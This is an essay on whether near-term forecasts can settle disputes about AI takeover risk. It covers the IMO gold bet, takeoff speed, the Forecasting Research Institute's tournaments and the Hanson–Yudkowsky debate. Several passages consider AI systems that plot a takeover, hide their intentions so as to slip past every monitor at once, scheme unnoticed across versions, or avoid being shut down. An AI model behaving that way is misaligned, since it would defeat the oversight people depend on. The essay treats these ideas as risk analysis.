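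Settling the question this way would take much more evidence. To get from 70% to 85%, the onlooker would need odds of seven to one that the model is right. That takes about 2.8 bits of evidence, or nearly three independent wins like this one, each counted in full. Even certainty that the model is right would only bring the onlooker to 90%.

### Does alignment get harder if takeoff is fast?

Takeoff speed links the medal to alignment more directly, because the argument does not rely on anyone's credibility. Developers would have far fewer chances to learn from alignment failures in weaker systems if AI went from harmless to overwhelming within weeks rather than years. Christiano thinks AI will probably take years, but possibly only months, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, and he says this "makes alignment harder".

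Some moderates reject the pessimists' conclusions partly because of their views on takeoff speed. In August 2025, several of them criticized MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, for leaving out the period when AIs are about as capable as people. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that researchers could use such a period to study misaligned AIs directly, get AIs to help with alignment research, and prepare defences against stronger systems. He thought three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, but he still put the chance of takeover at about 35%.

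*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects similar objections from reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The philosopher William MacAskill would ask whether humans can align an AI slightly weaker than AGI, then whether they and that AI together can align AGI, and so on for stronger systems. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. Clara Collier, whose review Harms was answering, argued that if progress is continuous, people will get more than one attempt at alignment.

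Harms agrees that a slow takeoff would help, but he does not think it would give people more than one chance. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers spotted late. People already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they still get only one attempt to deflect it. Similarly, developers may learn something from a weak AI that tries to take over and fails, but they do not gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. The book's scenario deliberately uses an AI that cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control.

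Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris with a story about a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Whatever the keepers learn from the baby dragon has to work on the adult the first time, whether the dragon grows up in a day or in ten years. He then imagined 24 things changing between AIs whose failures people survive and AIs whose failures kill everyone. Twelve of these changes show up early and careful researchers foresee six more, which leaves six surprises. He said everyone would die if those six made a third of the tested solutions fail.

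Shlegeris thought this showed that there was a risk, but not that the risk was high. He thought the danger depended on the gap between when AIs start wanting to take over and when they become able to. If they want to long before they can, people can catch weak AIs plotting and test ways to stop it. People would also benefit if AIs became far more capable than them long before wanting to take over, because they would have very capable helpers that were not plotting against them. The worst case is when the two come close together, which is more likely if progress is very fast. He also doubted that two dozen things would change at once, because machine learning does not usually have so many sudden breaks. Christiano similarly argues in his list of disagreements that developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent and need not rely on one big leap.

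Another commenter answered that the failure of a third of the solutions need not be fatal. If several systems monitor an AI for signs of plotting and any one of them can trigger a shutdown, two-thirds of them working is enough. This is a good point as long as the monitors do not all fail for the same reason, but an AI that has learned to hide its intentions might get past all of them at once. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argued that hidden plotting could cause a sudden break even if capabilities improve smoothly, because an AI could plot unnoticed through many versions until the first one able to take over did so. Someone replied that scheming is an unproven assumption.

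The pessimists seem right that a gradual takeoff still leaves a first critical try, and the moderates seem right that it makes that try more likely to succeed. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, raises the remaining question through a character who accepts that the risk is real at any speed but does not understand why her opponent is so sure that it is high.

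Evidence of a fast takeoff supports the pessimists' case less, though, if that case depends little on takeoff speed. Christiano's planned update would raise the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. To illustrate, a pessimist might put the probability of an AI takeover at 95% after a hard takeoff and 90% after a gradual one. The update would raise this person's overall probability of an AI takeover only from 91.5% to 92.5%. A moderate who thinks, like Shlegeris, that extra time divides the risk by three might say 90% and 30%, and would go from 48% to 60%. Evidence of a hard takeoff should therefore raise moderates' estimates much more than pessimists'. But the gold itself was weak evidence for a hard takeoff, so even the moderate should have moved by much less than 12 points.

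### A harder problem or less time to solve it

Those percentages are about the risk of a takeover, which can rise without alignment getting any harder. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare separates three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The medal is mainly relevant to the third, because it suggests powerful AI may arrive sooner.

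For example, suppose researchers are certain to solve alignment in 2040 and not before. Christiano's planned update on TAI by 2040 would then add 15 percentage points to the chance that it arrives before the solution, even though the problem would take just as long to solve. This is an extreme case, since nobody knows how long the problem will take and an AI built without a full solution might still behave well. But it shows how someone could become much more worried after the medal without changing their mind about how hard alignment is.

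One reader of Christiano's list of disagreements with Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2022. Christiano had given about a 15% chance of an AI singularity by 2030 and asked whether shorter timelines should change any of the disagreements. The reader thought most of them would remain. But if Christiano had given 50%, the reader expected he would predict a faster takeoff, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings and a significantly higher chance of doom.

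Losing calendar time may reduce preparation less than it seems if AI also speeds up alignment research, as Christiano expects, though he concedes that this doesn't eliminate the problem. METR's failure to get useful evaluations from AI models is a reason to doubt that speedup. If alignment research depends more than capabilities research on the judgement such evaluations require, it will progress more slowly than capabilities research as AI advances faster.

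Christiano wrote that alignment may well be very hard, but also that "even if it's easy we may well fail to solve it". Someone who agrees could reasonably respond to the medal by wanting slower AI development or more money for alignment research, without changing their estimate of how hard alignment is.

### Knowing the destination but not the route

Yudkowsky has long held that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. In an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, he describes a friend driving him to the airport. He cannot predict each turn his friend will make, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. In 2021 Ngo asked him whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had predicted what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that nothing much came to mind, and that his model implied he could only rarely know such things.

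This is a reasonable defence against people who think he should have a detailed forecast for every year, since he can have good reasons for thinking that superintelligence would be dangerous without knowing when AI will win an olympiad. But he is confident about the airport because he knows that his friend intends to go there and can drive. He would need similar knowledge about AI from the arguments about alien minds and unintended goals, and moderates dispute those arguments.

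People who know the destination can also usually predict something about the route. Halfway through the drive, the car should be closer to the airport than when it started. Christiano asked for such a prediction in the conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He was happy to hear that AGI would be unlike earlier technologies, but wished this would lead to "some before-end-of-days prediction" about how it would look different. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano seemed to be asking for something like predictions of global warming at the time of *Homo erectus*. He later offered one partial answer. He expected better software to matter more and more, compared with better hardware, as AGI got closer. He was more confident of this near the end, but thought it would be visible earlier.

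If Yudkowsky's model makes no predictions about the route, then the 16% was a personal hunch and the gold is no evidence for the model. If the 16% did come from the model, the gold counts in its favor, but similar forecasts that do badly must count against it. Pessimists cannot credit the theory with the medal and then dismiss failures because the theory is only about the end. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, expresses this worry in its title. Barnett and Besiroglu bet against short timelines in 2022, so they have at least accepted being judged by their own forecasts.

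Yudkowsky never expected weak AI systems to take over the world, so by the same rule, the fact that they have not does not count against him.

Predictions about how alignment problems appear would be far more useful than predictions about mathematics. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shlegeris described one possible test, based on the strange effects of training that researchers have already found. One example is "emergent misalignment", in which teaching a model one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave much more widely. Shlegeris said that if new effects this strange appeared with every tenfold increase in effective computing, and researchers could not find them in weaker models even when they went back and looked, he would start to expect more surprises at each further step. He did not think this had happened so far. Yudkowsky answered that what researchers could have found in weaker models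 does not matter, because people die from the problems researchers actually miss. Bettors would have to choose whether to count the problems researchers could not have found earlier or the ones they actually missed, but either would be much closer to the dispute about alignment than a gold medal.

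## Experiments that tested whether near-term forecasts settle disputes about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied whether near-term forecasts can settle disputes about AI risk, using many more people and questions than the olympiad bet. In one project, it checked whether people who forecast the next few years well tend to agree about the long run. In another, it asked people who disagreed about AI risk to find near-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

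### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 were experts on various threats to humanity and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, and also explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

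By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result on each of four AI tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
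| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The experts gave the olympiad gold about the same probability as Christiano did, and the superforecasters gave it less than a third of that. If the four results were independent, the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would multiply to about 65 to one in the experts' favor, but they are far from independent because all four depended on how much language models improved over the same three years. Still, anyone who saw only these questions would conclude that the experts were much better forecasters.

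Across all the questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

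A forecaster can therefore do well on a single question just because it happens to favor their general expectations. Yudkowsky expects more sudden advances than Christiano does, and that expectation helped him on the olympiad question. To tell whether he knows when to expect an advance, an observer would need several questions, including some where the same expectation could have made his forecast worse.

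The superforecasters' mistakes about AI seem to be more than bad luck, because other superforecasters made similar ones in a separate contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this contest, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 to forecast scores on AI benchmarks. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This is a good reason to trust people who know machine learning more than generalists about next year's benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to trust them more about the year 2100.

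### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the people who had forecast best so far were not noticeably more or less worried than the others.

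This result weakens the case for inferring the level of AI risk from a forecasting record, but it does not prove that no such link exists. There were only 38 questions, and many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual superforecasters and experts could not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. When questions are this easy for an algorithm, differences between good forecasters' scores are largely luck, which would hide a modest correlation. The scores also combine questions on hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks. Someone who thinks only a record on AI should count could reasonably ask for a separate analysis, though it would rest on even fewer questions.

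Educated members of the public forecast much less accurately than the tournament's participants, and the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. An onlooker would have done better by combining forecasts than by choosing between two groups of experienced forecasters.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so if he has said so, the result would favor the experts more strongly than the olympiad gold did.

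### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned people

AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI risk at the end of the tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk.

The institute responded in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what would resolve their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, and a version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" people, mostly AI safety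 researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The participants argued for eight weeks on a private forum and in video calls. Every two weeks, each skeptic met one-on-one with a concerned participant, and each had to summarise the other's views before they looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

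Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" before 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small movement had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

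Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two sides still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side had. Lasting disagreement is also common in adversarial collaborations like this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them, and only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and about 41% said it was complicated.

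### How much is a crux worth?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. All but one would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers worked out the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

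Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. The formula is

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q, and is defined as

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

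With base-2 logarithms, the answer is in bits. The logarithms give a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than subtracting the percentages would, which matters because the skeptics' numbers were so low.

In one example, a person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and has found a crux that is 20% likely to happen. If it happens, the person's estimate will drop to 6.2%. Otherwise, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The drop is worth about 0.18 bits and the rise about 0.008, so the crux has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.008, or roughly 0.04 bits. An infallible oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.81 bits to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle.

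That example is a good result. Each participant's own best question was worth 5.3% as much as the oracle to the median concerned participant and 9.5% as much to the median skeptic. No single question resolving by 2030 was worth more than 2.5% to the median member of either group.

The olympiad bet can be scored in the same way. For the onlooker in the earlier example, who was 70% confident that alignment is hard, the bet was about 0.25% as useful as being told whether alignment is hard, even if the onlooker counted the result in full. The example's numbers were invented, but they suggest that the bet was about a tenth as useful as the better questions in this study.

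### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

In the example above, the person has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 3.76 points in both directions, so the expected change is zero. This is true for every crux and every consistent forecaster, because a forecaster's current belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If that average were higher, the forecaster would already have reason to raise their estimate.

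During the project, one skeptic who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.000001% told others on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic then realised that this meant the forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten.

The same rule limits how much skeptics can expect to learn. Someone at 0.1% cannot coherently see more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, since that alone would push the average of their possible later forecasts above 0.1%. The low value of information for skeptics partly reflects this limit, so comparing each question with an oracle is fairer than comparing the groups in bits.

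A person can, however, expect an opponent to change their mind. Value of discrimination measures how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they learn the answer to a question. It is their current disagreement minus their average disagreement afterwards, so it is negative if they should expect to end up further apart. Calculating that average requires a probability for each answer, and the two people may disagree about those probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

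### The best shared crux

The question that did the most to bring the groups together was whether METR, or an evaluator with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The paper illustrates this with a typical pair of opponents, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
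|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The pooled chance that evaluators find the capabilities is about 22%. The reported expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.5, or about 5%. That 5% seems to have been calculated on the logarithmic scale and then applied to the gap in points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7. On either figure, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after resolving the best shared crux found.

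Blake and Yael would also disagree more if evaluators found the capabilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change his or her view. They would converge only if evaluators found nothing and Yael became less worried. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake to the capabilities being found, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

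The expected gap afterwards also depends on whose probability of the finding you use. With Yael's 31.5%, the gap is still 22.7 points, so she should expect no convergence. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. A useful crux, like a useful bet, therefore needs an event that the two sides consider unequally likely, but it also has to change what they believe about the larger question.

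A similar opportunity for bets appeared when each group's value of information was recalculated with the other group's probabilities. For the median skeptic, the dangerous-capabilities question had about 120 times the value of information when the calculation used the concerned group's probability of a yes, so if the concerned group is right about AI, the skeptics will be far more surprised than they expect.

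AI agents can now complete much longer tasks without help than they could in 2023, which brings the first two capabilities closer. Avoiding shutdown outside a test is a separate ability, and the answer is yes only if an evaluator establishes all three. Some concerned participants said a yes would make them less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch such behaviour in time, while others would be more worried because it would mean that powerful AI was arriving sooner.

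### Which questions would change minds

The concerned group's most informative questions mostly concerned alignment. The figures below are medians, and the last column compares each question with the oracle.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Share of oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 2.4% |
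| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | 5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 25% | 1.4% |

The five researchers were Christiano, Neel Nanda, Ngo, Shah and Soares. The last row looks odd because the median probability of catastrophe does not rise above the group's initial 25%. Each number is a separate median, though, and individuals moved in different directions.

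The skeptics' best question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried about AI by 2030. Their second best was whether superforecasters would expect a technology capable of causing human extinction to exist by 2100. They also wanted to see whether an AI would influence an election on its own initiative, or seek power in a way that made its developers shut it down. The skeptics wanted demonstrations, whereas the concerned group gave more weight to theory.

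Each group would be most influenced by people like its own members. This probably reflects more than deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their views at all. If the researchers stayed worried, the concerned group would become slightly more worried and the skeptics would not, so this question was expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%.

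Near-term economic effects were close to useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing about AI risk from finding out whether the American economy grows by 4% a year until 2030. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and 4% growth was not very surprising.

The participants also forecast whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, a gap wide enough for a good bet. The question was also more informative to the concerned group than any question resolving by 2030. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to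 be dangerous. Growth was one of the topics on which Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet in late 2021. Even if they had found one, onlookers could have drawn opposite conclusions about alignment from the result.

Many capability milestones also scored poorly. Reliable, bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car each had about half a percent of the oracle's value for the median concerned participant and none for the median skeptic.

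The question closest to the olympiad bet was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. The list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The computer-checked proof by Alpöge and Claude that Williams reported in November 2026 therefore probably counts, although a panel of experts decides. The median skeptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The likelihood ratio is two to one, the same as for the olympiad gold, but this time it favors the group that was less worried about AI. Hardly anyone would take that as a reason to worry less, and the participants had said beforehand that the answer would barely affect their views. Its value was 0.3% of the oracle's for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic.

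These rankings are rough. Each group had only 11 people, so recruiting someone else could have changed the order of many questions. Ten-minute forecasts were also unstable. When participants first considered AI causing two disasters of increasing size, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than if the disasters did not happen, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People also may not know how they will react. Concerned participants mostly did not expect new policies to change their minds much, but several lowered their forecasts that spring because of how policymakers were responding to AI.

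### Pessimists and moderates are a different pair

The skeptics and the concerned group shared fewer assumptions than pessimists and moderates do, even though the gap between their forecasts was smaller, in percentage points, than the gap between a pessimist at 90% and a moderate at 20%. Pessimists and moderates both think AI could overpower humanity within decades, and they argue about alignment in the same terms. The skeptics doubted that long theoretical arguments could support a forecast at all, and thought it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone.

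The skeptics also expected AI's effects to unfold over a much longer period. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar odds, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the skeptics, that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Much of the dispute was about whether disaster would come this century.

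The focus on extinction is another reason for caution. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than such outcomes. Yudkowsky and Christiano argue largely about whether AI will take over, which it could do while leaving people alive.

The 5% figure does not apply directly to pessimists and moderates. They trust more of the same people, and a crux about alignment research might change both groups' forecasts. The list of five researchers includes a leading pessimist, Soares, and a leading moderate, Christiano. The skeptics' favourite questions would be less useful, because pessimists and moderates already agree that AI could become dangerous enough to kill everyone.

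The requirements for a good crux should carry over, because they follow from how probabilities work. The two sides have to disagree about whether an event will happen, and the outcome has to affect what they believe about the risk. They will find it hard to converge if they interpret the outcome in opposite ways, which could easily happen with evidence of misbehaviour in AI systems. If evaluators catch a model trying to avoid shutdown, a moderate may be reassured that people are learning from weak systems, while a pessimist may expect a stronger model to hide such attempts.

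The study may already contain a small version of that dispute. By the end, the concerned participants' forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find out whether the forecasts differed because participants had different accounts of how AI could go wrong, but eleven people were too few to tell.

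## Scoring old arguments that were never staked

Yudkowsky and Christiano gave their olympiad probabilities before anyone knew the result. More often, people argue about who was right by rereading what each side wrote years earlier. They have to choose which claims to count, decide what the writers meant, and guess what probability each side would have given the outcome, because a likelihood ratio needs both probabilities and nobody wrote them down. They make these guesses already knowing what happened, and often with an opinion about who deserves to win.

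### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The main example is the debate about rapid self-improvement that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book of more than 700 pages that collects their blog posts, a live debate from 2011 and some later summaries. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that improved itself, within weeks or even hours, until it was far more capable than the rest of the world. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, as many AI projects traded and copied each other's advances.

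In November 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that he had done better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tested this by searching the book for predictions that later events gave evidence about. For each one, 1a3orn informally judged a likelihood ratio, without numbers, by asking whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years.

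| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains? | Probably | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AIs find it easy to share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI carry over to others? | Not easily | Yes | Hanson |
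| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Mostly not | Yes | Too unclear to call |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Depends on the reading |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

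The dispute over Cyc was the easiest to score. Cyc's staff typed in facts about the world by hand, in a form that a program could reason about. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import this knowledge, and thought AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of it was bogus. Language models learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc. 1a3orn pointed out that a determined defender of Hanson could still say that Cyc has customers and may eventually succeed.

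Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson wrote that AI advances when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods "more vigorously", which fairly describes how deep learning took off in 2012. One commenter objected that running a mind is different from discovering how to build one, and that a trained language model could already run on a laptop. Another replied that models small enough to do so were much worse than the best ones and could not keep learning. Yudkowsky argued that researchers used so much computing power because they weren't clever enough to do without it. He may be right, but it is hard to think of an observation from those years that would contradict this explanation.

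The verdict on sharing knowledge drew the most direct disagreement. 1a3orn admitted that AIs were not trading knowledge, but gave the point to Hanson because people easily reuse parts of one neural network in another. Two commenters would have given it to Yudkowsky, since developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Others cited research on averaging or connecting networks, though averaging seems to require networks that shared their early training. The participants mostly agreed about the technology but disagreed about what Yudkowsky had claimed.

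Calls like this can decide the winner. Any ratios assigned to 1a3orn's verdicts would be invented, but suppose each clear verdict counts as two to one and the slight one as 1.2 to one. Hanson then leads by 3.3 to one. If the two questions about sharing are treated as one, his lead falls to 1.7 to one. If they stay separate but the disputed one goes to Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky leads by 1.2 to one.

The result also depends on when an argument is scored. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view that AI could do without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought it was weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools might do so. By 2023 the most general AI systems were language models trained on a large share of all human writing, which looks much better for Hanson.

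Memory is also a poor guide to what people predicted. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had argued against Hanson by pointing out that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", and that GPT-3's range of abilities had since proved him more right than he expected. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The book did contain a related claim, that an AI able to do research as well as people would be able to do many other things, but not the claim that simple designs would be enough.

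Christiano had reached a different verdict the year before, in the comments under the 2022 post by Jotto999. He thought Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 disagreements looked better overall, mainly because Hanson's timelines were so bad. Hanson had got his estimate of about 300 years by asking researchers how far their fields had come. One researcher had reported 5% progress in 20 years towards human-level reasoning by analogy. Christiano tried ten puzzles of the kind she studied on OpenAI's then-current model, and it got nine right.

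But Christiano counted AI's growth into an industry of billion-dollar projects heavily against Yudkowsky, because it made a takeover by nine people in a basement look even less likely than in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, and that nine of them could probably have made most of the same progress. Christiano then made several predictions, including that teams would get larger. Ten months later someone counted almost 300 names in the credits for GPT-4, and Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view. Because Christiano had made a prediction that could turn out wrong, they made more progress in ten months than people usually make by rereading the debate.

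### Who has a track record?

Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. Forecasters who want credit should register their forecasts in advance, word them so that people will agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. The debate with Hanson meets none of these standards.

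Yudkowsky provoked the post by mocking Metaculus in spring 2022, when its forecast for a weak form of AGI moved several years closer. He wrote that people were updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", but he had not published his own forecast for the same question. He had said only that his median for AGI seemed to fall well before 2050, and that he feared any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions.

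Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what Metaculus would predict its own forecast to be three years later, which implied that the date would move closer again, and by May it had. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A third commenter thought most Metaculus forecasters would also have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years, because the date fluctuated so much. The median date continued to fluctuate, from 2036 at one point in July 2022 to 2043 in September and 2038 some time later, so a scorer could have shown Yudkowsky to be right or wrong by choosing which dates to compare.

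Yudkowsky also had defenders. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said Yudkowsky had never actually claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky had been right about the most important thing a decade earlier, when most people thought AGI was impossible, unimportant or 50 to 100 years away. Bensinger argued that someone can think Metaculus is wrong about one question without having to beat it on hundreds. He also passed on a colleague's point that you can know a share is overpriced without knowing when its price will fall.

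These are reasonable points, but they don't explain why Yudkowsky couldn't publish a wide range of dates. Another commenter suggested that if Yudkowsky is right about doom, nobody will be around to give him credit, and if he gets the date wrong, people will use it to dismiss everything else he says. That is a real risk, and it may well justify keeping quiet about dates, but it doesn't justify claiming to have beaten people who published theirs.

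### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

A month later, Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued more broadly in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

Some of Garfinkel's examples were predictions whose dates had passed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Other examples depend on the reader agreeing with Garfinkel. He thought, for instance, that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s could not justify the roughly 50% chance of doom Yudkowsky gave at the time.

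Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would have to correct something. One passage shows how easily a scorer can misstate a forecast. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested world output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. A footnote gives Yudkowsky's actual answer, that this "doesn't sound right" unless it meant only the last stage, after some years of slower improvement and once an AI already had nanotechnology. Garfinkel says this is still an extreme forecast, but it differs slightly from the one in his main text. After the discussion, he wrote that he should have either defended his claim about deference more fully or dropped it, but he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

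Ngo gave the best reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. You could not write a similar post about most other researchers, because they have made no big claims that could be checked. Scoring people this way rewards those who say little or repeat the average opinion. Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and on that measure he rated Yudkowsky above almost anyone.

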